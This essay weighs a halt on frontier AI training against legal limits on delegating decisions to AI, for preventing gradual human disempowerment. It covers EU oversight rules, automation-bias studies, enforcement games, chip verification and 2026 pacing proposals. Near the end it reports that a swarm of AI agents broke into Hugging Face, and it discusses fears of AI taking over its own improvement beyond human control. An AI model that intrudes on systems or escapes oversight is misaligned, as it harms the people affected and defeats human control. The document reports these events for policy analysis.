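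Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a government can take decisions about benefits away from its staff with very simple software. From 2015 the government automatically averaged people's annual income and demanded repayment from those who seemed to have received too much, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple arithmetic, so a halt on AI training would not have prevented it. But claimants went to court, the government eventually abandoned the scheme, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

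Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The courts gave an ordinary citizen enough influence to change how the police used the technology.

War offers fewer chances to correct mistakes. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. If the officers were right, people still approved the strikes but sometimes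 contributed almost nothing to the decision.

A handful of notorious cases show that a state can lose human judgement without frontier models, but not how common this is, because journalists rarely report on offices where staff check the computer's advice carefully. Many of the people affected by Lavender had no vote in the country using it, so they had little influence to lose.

### How much further could existing models spread?

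Furman told Feng Difan in July that people use only a small part of what current models can do, which would remain true even if the models never improved again. Feng reported this in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI has really raised productivity. Furman said that most firms have not adopted AI on any real scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to get large benefits from it. He expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

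Anthropic tried to measure the unused part by occupation. In computing and mathematics, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Anthropic's measure of how much of that work people actually do with Claude was 33%. In office and administrative jobs, the theoretical share was 90%. These theoretical shares aren't a ceiling on what AI can do, because the ratings behind them date from early 2023 and models have improved enormously since then. The ratings also count any task AI could help somebody do twice as fast, even if it couldn't do the task alone. The 33% leaves out work people do with competitors' AI.

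Nobody has a good estimate of where the spread would stop. Anthropic has illustrated the possible scale for jobs. If employers laid off the most exposed tenth of workers, American unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, compared with the 10% it reached in the Great Recession. The great majority of workers would still have jobs that somebody needed them to do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is capable of far more than it is used for, and expect that gap to close slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can reorganise around it, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

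History gives some support to the view that organisations will need time to put existing models to use. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, used the example of electric power. Factories had been built around a central engine that drove every machine through belts, and manufacturers had to redesign them before electricity was much use. A bank may likewise have to rebuild its records and procedures before AI can run its lending. But software spreads faster than machinery, and existing models can help with the reorganising. Michael Barr (2026), a governor at the Federal Reserve, thinks people may adopt AI much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance, which would leave workers and firms less time to adapt.

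Lavender fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI diffuses slowly. If Abraham's sources were accurate, an army adopted AI early for about the most dangerous use there is, and supervision became a formality. Institutions under pressure may not wait until they can use a system safely. The slow-diffusion view fits peacetime hospitals and banks much better, since they have regulators and lawyers to worry about.

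Slow diffusion weakens the case for an immediate halt because people would have longer to notice problems. Large unused capability also weakens it, because much of the damage could still happen after training stopped. Both arguments depend heavily on why the capability goes unused. For example, language models could help authorise repeat prescriptions and send them to pharmacies, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for this. If the obstacle is awkward software, somebody will probably fix it during a halt, whereas a law requiring a doctor's approval could prevent this use for as long as it remains in force.

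## What limits on delegation and deployment are possible, and do they work?

A law that allows only doctors to write prescriptions limits delegation to AI, however capable AI becomes. If governments could pass enough laws like this, and the laws worked, people could keep their influence without a halt to frontier development, and the third premise of the case for a halt would fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in particular domains, and restricting AI from owning assets or taking part in markets. It also suggests progressive taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or too hard to hold to account.

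They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, partly because companies could evade them and a country that acted alone would put itself at a disadvantage. They also doubt that people could follow what AI was doing, because it would work too fast and on too large a scale, and this would be a problem even in a country with no rivals. Governments have now written versions of most of these rules, so it is possible to examine what each would protect.

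### Keeping a person in the loop

The most ambitious oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a computer recommends.

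Nobody has to follow this rule yet, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not specify how many cases that person may handle in an hour or how often they should disagree with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point to an uneven division of responsibility between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the organisation using the system sets the overseers' workload, which probably matters more.

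The article sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, and people in those areas can be jailed because of a wrongful match, as Robert Williams was in Detroit.

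An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" (quoted in Silveira, 2023, *Automated individual decision-making and profiling*) if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule binds whoever makes the decision, whether a bank or a ministry. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or a contract makes the automated decision necessary.

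Companies can avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person take the final step. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only helped prepare the decision, which the bank then made. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* notes that the rule may not apply when the lender relies heavily on other factors, and that regulators have yet to explain what counts as "strongly".

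The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states seem to have resisted the change. Their first compromise text apparently dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament has not yet settled its own, so the old rule still applies.

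### Reserving particular decisions

Some laws go beyond requiring oversight and reserve certain decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's circumstances. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork.

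Rules for employers have been harder to enact. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the system's output was the main reason for the decision, a person would have had to gather and review other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, calling its restrictions too broad.

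New York City's law on hiring software, which the city began to enforce in 2023, is milder. Employers must publish a yearly audit for racial and sexual bias if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had students check 391 employers and found 18 audits. Many of the other employers may have been obeying the law, since each employer largely decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough role to be covered. A company can avoid the audit by saying that its managers make the decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

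The most widely supported limit of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. These are political statements without inspections, but they show that rivals can agree to reserve a decision for people when both fear the alternative.

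The American promise also covers the stage of informing the people who decide on a launch, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the final decision. The difference matters because a leader with six minutes to decide and one AI-written assessment to go on would still formally be in control. In 1983, a human at the informing stage caught an error. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. He had no authority to launch anything, but he judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors so.

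### Owning property and running companies

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property and sign contracts. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these measures, counts these four laws and bills in twelve states. The newest law is Tennessee's, which took the form of a bill that became law in April 2026. It excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

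No AI system was a legal person in these states before, so the laws take nothing away from anyone, which may be why they pass so easily. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. The contrast with California's employment bill fits the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that a limit meets more resistance when adopting it means giving up more value.

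A ban on AI personhood could matter later. If AI systems could own what they earned, wealth might pass out of human hands altogether, and a ban would prevent that version of disempowerment. Wealth that people own and AI controls is a harder problem. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued about a decade ago that existing American law already lets people deliberately give a program control of wealth. Someone sets up a company whose rules hand its management to the program, and then every human member resigns.

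A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would block that route. It would void the appointment of any AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also stop AI from owning or controlling property, and attribute any property an AI manages to the person responsible for that AI. Owners would have to keep "proper oversight and control" of any system that could affect people's welfare. A committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025.

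Even this bill would allow a human board to approve everything the company's AI proposes. The bill does identify someone to sue, which is useful because directors who might have to pay for a bad decision have a reason to review it first. But it mainly affects who is liable, and directors can be liable for decisions they no longer understand.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* and The Regulatory Review criticize these measures for a different reason: they consider it premature to settle AI's status by statute. Many of the bills also declare that AI cannot be conscious, which is irrelevant to keeping people influential. A legislature can bar AI from owning a bank without taking a view on whether it has feelings, and Tennessee's wording comes close to doing so. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on personhood and accepts that personhood might let AI systems legally accumulate resources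 and power.

Financial markets show how participation can be limited when people no longer approve each action. Since 2018 EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, set limits on orders and be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. Nobody proposes that a person should approve each trade, because trades take a tiny fraction of a second. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. A stop button limits the damage from a fault once people have noticed and understood it, but software controlled the firm's trading even when it worked properly.

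### Taxes and norms

Taxes apply to whoever profits from AI, and they can change whether employers find automation worthwhile without forbidding it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25% to 34%, and software and equipment at about 5%. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program therefore faces a lower tax rate on the program. Governments could narrow that gap without deciding which jobs AI may do. South Korea took a small step in 2017, when it announced a cut in its tax relief for companies that invest in automation.

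How a government spends the money matters at least as much. Kulveit and colleagues want taxes on AI revenue both to redistribute income and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Redistribution keeps people fed but leaves them dependent on the state. A subsidy that keeps nurses, officials and soldiers in their jobs also preserves the need for their cooperation, which, according to the thesis, has protected people. But a subsidised job that an employer would willingly abolish gives its holder little bargaining power, and a government could end the subsidy in one budget.

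Norms aren't binding, but they may influence private choices that laws don't cover, such as a lonely man's decision to spend his evenings talking to a chatbot. No official has to approve that decision, and few people would want one to. Governments have mostly acted to protect children. New York is bringing in wider restrictions on how companion chatbots may behave towards them, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). For adults, the pressure would have to come from other people's disapproval, and it is hard to see how that would build while so many of those people use the same products.

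### Approval before release

A deployment limit acts earlier, by keeping a model from reaching users at all. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a limit in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares AI models to aircraft and would require any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to pass tests by a qualified outside body. The government could block a release if it judged the risks unacceptable, and he writes that it should also be possible to reverse a release.

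Amodei would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wants the scope to be narrow partly to prevent arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The list does not include gradual disempowerment, so a model that refused to help with weapons and never disobeyed would presumably pass even if it did the work of every claims clerk in the country.

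Adding gradual disempowerment as a fifth danger would be difficult, because a laboratory test can't measure it. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and check its answers. But whether the model causes people to lose influence depends on how insurers, ministries and armies use it over the following years. One insurer might use it to advise staff, while another uses the same model to replace them.

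Amodei separately suggests policies for jobs, including tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, and perhaps a basic income if demand for labour falls permanently. He hopes these policies can gain time by slowing job losses. In the earlier arithmetic, they would lower a, the rate of adoption, while C, the ceiling on what AI can do, kept rising. He also wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee fully autonomous weapons. This is closer to a real limit on delegation because it tries to replace one safeguard that soldiers provide, the chance that somebody will refuse an unlawful order.

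Since 2023, China has required companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A company that uses a model only internally does not need this approval, although much of the delegation happens inside companies.

If a government blocked the release of models for being too capable, the effect on most of the economy would be much like that of a halt, since nobody could delegate work to a model they couldn't get. But the developer could still train the next model and use it for its own research or investments, so its capabilities would increasingly exceed everyone else's. Blocking releases without limiting internal use might therefore protect workers from replacement while making one company far more powerful. Reversing a release would work only for models that users reach through the developer's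 servers, because nobody can recall copies of a model's parameters once the developer has published them.

### How much does the person in the loop decide?

Most of the rules above rely at some point on a person checking the AI's work. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well radiologists do this. In the study, 27 radiologists graded breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

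| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were false, which no hospital would tolerate, and people probably check less closely when mistakes are rare. On the other hand, participants may have been less careful because nobody's health depended on their answers.

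Human review can be worse in real offices than in the laboratory. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. Cigna disputed the account and said that the software only did simple sorting. If the figures are right, licensed doctors made every refusal but could not have read the files. California's later law requires doctors to consider the patient's circumstances, but sets no minimum time for this.

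Poland tried something similar from 2014, when a computer program began sorting unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff at job centres could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. Some also assumed the computer was more objective than they were. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

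Whether staff catch a system's mistakes is a better test of whether they are still thinking than how often they disagree with it, since they would rarely disagree with an excellent system either. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had been shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the family and had been doing the job before the software was introduced.

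Allegheny County's experience is some evidence that human oversight can work, although *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum essay on Article 14, argues that there is no evidence that it does. Independent information and practice at deciding without the machine helped in Allegheny County, but organisations tend to lose both as they automate.

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green makes the fullest case against relying on oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also found that because the policies promise a safeguard, they make it easier for governments to adopt systems that they should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the official who signed gets the blame instead of the people who chose and built the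 system.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show by experiment that its form of oversight works, before using it. The public could then examine the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This resembles Amodei's approval process, but it judges a particular use instead of a model, which suits the problem of gradual disempowerment much better. However, it would be slow, and a government that wanted to automate quickly would probably find experiments that supported its case.

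### Who decides a welfare claim?

Suppose a ministry uses AI to rank benefit claims by how likely they are to be invalid. The AI marks a fifth of them for refusal, and an official has to approve every decision. In this invented example, reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, while checking the AI's summary and signing takes two. The official works seven hours a day and has 120 claims to finish.

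Signing all 120 files takes her 240 minutes, which leaves 180 minutes, enough to spend another 18 on each of ten files. If the AI is wrong about 12 of the 120 and she can't spot the errors from the summaries, she can expect to find one and sign off on the other 11. She might do better if she recognises odd cases, as the workers in Allegheny County did, but her successor may never have decided a claim without the AI.

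The ministry can comply with Article 14 throughout, because the official has been trained on automation bias, can reverse any decision and has a stop button. Article 22 is more likely to constrain the ministry, because a court might find that it draws strongly on the ranking. But Article 22 also lets EU countries authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards, so the ministry could ask parliament to pass such a law.

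Suppose a new minister wants to refuse 30% of claims instead of 20%. Before the ministry used the AI, hundreds of officials would have had to become harsher. Some would have objected, some would have talked to journalists, and others would have quietly kept paying people. With the AI, a contractor changes one number, the officials keep signing, and nobody breaks the oversight rule. This would happen even if the AI never made a factual mistake, so studies of automation bias don't capture it, because they measure errors. The ministry no longer needs the officials' consent. Kulveit and colleagues call that need implicit alignment.

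One remedy is for the official to decide every claim before she sees the AI's opinion. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. This remedy would also be very expensive here, since one official can read only 21 files a day.

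A cheaper design lets the AI approve claims but never refuse them. The 24 claims it would have refused go to officials, mixed with six it would have approved. The officials see the original documents but not the score. They decide all 30 claims and must give a written reason, based on the file, for any refusal.

| Design | Officials needed for 120 claims a day | Claims that a person reads properly |
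|---|---|---|
| AI ranks, official signs | 1 | 10 |
| Official decides every claim first | 5.7 | 120 |
| AI may approve, only officials may refuse | 1.4 | 30, including every refusal |

Under the last design, a minister who changes the number only sends more files to the officials, who can still find the claims valid. The six extra files show how often the AI approves claims it shouldn't, and keep officials from assuming that every file they receive is suspect. Officials would decide a quarter of all claims unaided, slightly more than the 20% that preserved much of people's skill in the simulations by Park and colleagues. The ministry would have to keep the AI from summarising those files, and would sometimes pay people it shouldn't.

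This works because refusing a claim is the step that hurts someone, and the ministry can wait 20 minutes for it. An army could use the same principle by letting AI cancel a strike but never approve one, though its officers may feel they can't spare the time. The principle would be little help on a trading floor. An insurer could adopt it, but its claims office would need about 40% more staff than a rival's where people only signed off on decisions.

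## Which would hold better against competition, a halt or limits on use?

An insurer has a reason to get round a limit on delegating work to AI, even one that works well inside its claims office, because complying means paying for extra staff. AI developers would be similarly tempted to break a halt, because one that kept training while the others stopped would soon have the best model on the market. The third premise, that lesser limits would fail, therefore depends partly on which of the two rules governments could enforce.

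### Two insurers and a fine

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and each can leave claims decisions to people or delegate them to AI. The points in this game cover everything the owners care about, including control of their company as well as profit.

| What the insurer does | Its points if the rival keeps human decisions | Its points if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps human decisions | 3 | 1 |
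| Delegates | 4 | 2 |

The insurer gains 1 point by delegating, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if neither had delegated. Competition has made them pass the savings on to customers, and neither board now knows much about why its company refuses a claim.

A law against delegating could rescue the insurers. If the fine is 5 points and inspectors catch 20% of breaches, an insurer that cheats can expect to lose 1 point in fines, which equals its gain from cheating. A higher detection rate would deter it. Suppose better models raise the gain to 3. An insurer that delegates alone gets 6, one that keeps its people while its rival delegates loses 1, and if both delegate they still get 2 each. Inspectors would then have to catch more than 60% of breaches to deter cheating. If the gain rose above the 5-point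 fine, even catching every breach wouldn't deter it.

A halt could therefore keep delegation limits enforceable by holding down what companies gain from breaking them. The gain would still grow somewhat, since existing models would get cheaper and companies would build better software around them. But if it rose only to 1.5, catching a little over 30% of breaches would be enough.

Governments could instead raise the fine to 15, which would bring the required figure back to 20% even with the better models. A company can't pay more than it owns, but an insurer also needs a licence, and losing it would hurt more than almost any fine. A small software firm with no licence and few assets would be much harder to deter.

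The game favors delegation limits in one respect, because both owners want a law that saves them from a race that would leave them worse off. If staff and claimants bore most of the harm, the owners might do better when everybody delegated. They would then have a reason to lobby against the law as well as to break it.

### Krueger's three options

Krueger thinks limits on delegation would be nearly unenforceable. In his interviews with Mattila, he described three ways the world could go. People could use AI as much as they like and hope that it is aligned well enough and that competing interests balance out. He expects many people to adopt AI they don't trust, because they need a job now and the harm comes later. Governments could instead "lock it down" by policing what everyone does with any computer, which he considers dangerous and likely to fail. Or they could remove advanced AI and the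 means of producing it, which is what he wants.

He thinks a rule that keeps a person in the loop would in practice mean locking everything down. AI is software that people can run on a personal computer, and he expects an open version of any worrying system to appear within about a year.

This is convincing about private individuals. A government would have to search a landlord's laptop to find out whether he had let a chatbot choose his tenants. But banks, insurers, ministries and armies make most of the decisions that matter most to the thesis, and they keep records and employ people who can complain. An inspector could ask an insurer for the name of the person who refused a claim, how long they spent on it and how often they had overruled the AI. She would look for figures like the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal. Tax authorities enforce complicated rules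 on millions of businesses in much this way, by demanding records and auditing a small share of the businesses.

Somebody has to do the auditing, though, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that a weak rule will produce little compliance. Krueger's point about personal computers also applies inside the office. An official who has to decide 30 claims unaided could photograph each file and ask a model on her own phone what to do. Her employer might not know, and the log would record a plausible 20 minutes spent on each file.

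Krueger also told Mattila that shareholders might sue a company for letting people make decisions that AI makes better. A legal limit on delegating decisions to AI would help the directors, since they could reply that the law required people to make those decisions.

The argument about personal computers also counts against a halt, because a ban on training would not stop people from using models whose parameters are already public. In the discussion under *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post about whether a pause would work, one commenter wrote that models as good as the best of six months earlier now run on a high-end laptop. If this passing remark is even roughly right, people would still have AI that can do a good deal of office work even if every large data centre were removed. Krueger's argument is a reason to prevent the next generation of models, but it gives a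 halt no advantage over delegation limits in dealing with the models people already have.

### Chips and data centres

Training is easier to police than use because few organisations can train frontier models. Hundreds of thousands of firms might break a limit on delegation, but a frontier training run needs an enormous number of the most advanced chips, in one place or a few linked places, and only a few companies make those chips.

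*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post proposing a deal between the United States and China, borrows its verification method from nuclear arms control. Each country would declare its largest data centres, as countries now declare nuclear sites. Inspectors would account for chips and memory, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for uranium and plutonium, and would visit the sites, sometimes at short notice. The post argues that this would be easier than nuclear verification, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is visible from space and gives off unmistakable heat, and because the supply chain for advanced chips has only a few chokepoints.

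The deal would cap how many gigawatts of data centres each country could add, so it would slow development rather than halt it. It would also restrict the running of finished models, which a halt on training alone would not. However, the post appeals to AI companies by pointing out that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so revenue could catch up with capability while the race slowed. Much of that revenue would come from firms handing more work to existing models, which is what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about.

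Events in 2026 showed how quickly a government can act against a few large developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Officials probably could not get a hundred thousand insurers, shops and law firms to change how they used AI that quickly. But these were restrictions on release, and although customers notice when a popular model is withdrawn, a company could break a ban on training without any of them knowing.

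A halt that allows people to go on using AI would also be hard to verify, a problem that Krueger's plan avoids. The same chips can train a model or run one, so inspectors couldn't just count chips and would have to go inside the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside auditors check how each company divides its computing power, with a minimum share for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so a company that used it to build a better model would be handing that work to its competitors.

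Companies could still relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that holds up when companies try to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss actual capability work, and they exclude activities that need little computing power. This exclusion keeps the definition manageable but leaves a gap, since tuning a finished model takes little computing power and can improve it a lot. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

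Delegation limits have a similar problem, because it can be just as hard to tell whether an official decided a claim or merely signed it. But inspectors of a halt would have far fewer places to visit, and they would have some help from the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. It has published its own figures, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. This is a promising start, though the company is still free to train, so welcoming inspectors does not yet require it to give up much.

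### Would countries cheat?

Insurers obey limits on AI use partly because a court can fine them. China and the United States would face no such fine for breaking a halt, so the main penalty would be that everyone else resumed training.

The points from the first game show why speed of detection matters. Suppose two countries get 3 points a year each while both observe a halt. A country that trains in secret gets 4 a year until the other finds out, after which they race and get 2 each. Compared with observing the halt, the cheat gains a point for every year it goes undetected and loses one for every year afterwards. If its rival finds out after one year, the cheat is worse off by the end of the third. If detection takes five years, the cheat stays ahead until the tenth, by which time the leader who ordered the secret training has probably left office. And if a few years of secret training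 produced a lead that nobody could close, the threat to start racing again would come too late.

Limits on delegation are even harder to check across borders. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether a general read the file before approving a strike. But a country can adopt many of these limits without a treaty. For example, it can require every insurer that sells policies to its residents, including foreign ones, to have people decide refusals, so no insurer gains an advantage in that market by automating them. The limits are most exposed to foreign competition in export industries and armies, while a halt is exposed in every sector because a better model trained abroad could be on sale at home the next day.

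*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* contains a prediction that a halt would fail. Antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, is "pretty sure" that nobody could regulate the training of new AI for more than three or four years without defection, and probably not for that long. Antra argues that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it can be more useful when kept secret. A nuclear weapon is useful mainly as a threat, so its owner wants others to know about it, while a secret AI system can make money or plan a campaign unnoticed. There is already a lot of untracked computing power, and antra expects any serious threat of regulation to scatter it onto the black market. Few people outside the leading companies now look for much cheaper ways of training, since they assume the leaders will find them first, but under a ban these outsiders would have a chance to get there first.

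Others in the discussion replied that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. One guessed that governments could track about a hundred times more computing power than would escape them. Antra answered that research into better designs needs billions of dollars and many megawatts, but not gigawatts, and could be concealed. Another commenter asked why this research would become more profitable, since companies already have strong reasons to pursue it. But putting scale off limits would seem to strengthen those reasons, because a more efficient method would then be the only way to get ahead, and it would be worth most to somebody who was cheating.

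The figure of three or four years is a guess, and antra gives no calculation for it, but it is not an unreasonable one. If the power needed to train a model slightly better than today's best started at one gigawatt and fell threefold every year, it would be about 12 megawatts after four years, which is much easier to hide. Progress on methods would presumably be slower if most researchers obeyed the ban, and inspectors could start tracking smaller groups of chips. Even so, a halt would need stricter enforcement every year to stay as effective as it was at the start.

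The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much it would matter if a halt collapsed. In it, D is the share of tasks and decisions that people have handed over to AI, and C is the share that available AI could take over. The table below shows D after ten years, using the same invented numbers that led to a D of 78% with no policy.

| Policy | Holds for ten years | Collapses after four years |
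|---|---|---|
| Halt | 37% | 55% |
| Delegation limit | 56% | 75% |

A halt that lasted only four years would do about as much good by year ten as a delegation limit that lasted all ten. Models keep improving under a delegation limit, so companies rush to use far better models when it collapses, whereas after a halt developers have to resume improving models from where they stopped. This advantage depends on progress having really stopped during the halt. If secret research and stockpiled chips brought C straight to where it would have been without a halt, D would reach 76%, and the halt would have achieved almost nothing.

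This gives the third premise some support. Delegation limits have to last a long time, and they get harder to enforce as models improve, so limits alone would probably weaken if progress were fast. If progress is as slow as Erdil expects, the temptation to break the limits grows slowly too, and good auditing might be enough to maintain them. Neither case favours a halt without delegation limits, because people would keep handing work to existing models.

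Whether a halt could begin depends mainly on the United States and China. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class researchers but too little computing power, and that they stay close to American developers by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying American models. If that is right, a halt in the United States alone would slow Chinese developers somewhat, since they would have no new American models to copy, but they would still be free to overtake American developers.

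IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before they are needed. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. A country can sensibly do both if it wants to keep its options open, but building more data centres would leave more for a later agreement to restrain.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

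All of this is closer to practical politics than it was a year ago. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

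Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* reports that the signatories feared AI might take over AI research and improve faster than anybody could understand or control. Their stated reason was not gradual disempowerment, and they did not ask for a pause.

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he was convinced because AI was helping to build its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also lists economic disruption among the risks of AI and thinks slower progress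 would give society time to deliberate about how to use it. These points are close to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, but they aren't what convinced him.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that sets a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei also backs three bills on chips, as a way to restrain China while American companies take precautions.

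Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leading company may gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make them wrong. The agreement the US government had reached by the end of September was much weaker. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is equivalent to a law with no fine in the insurers' game.

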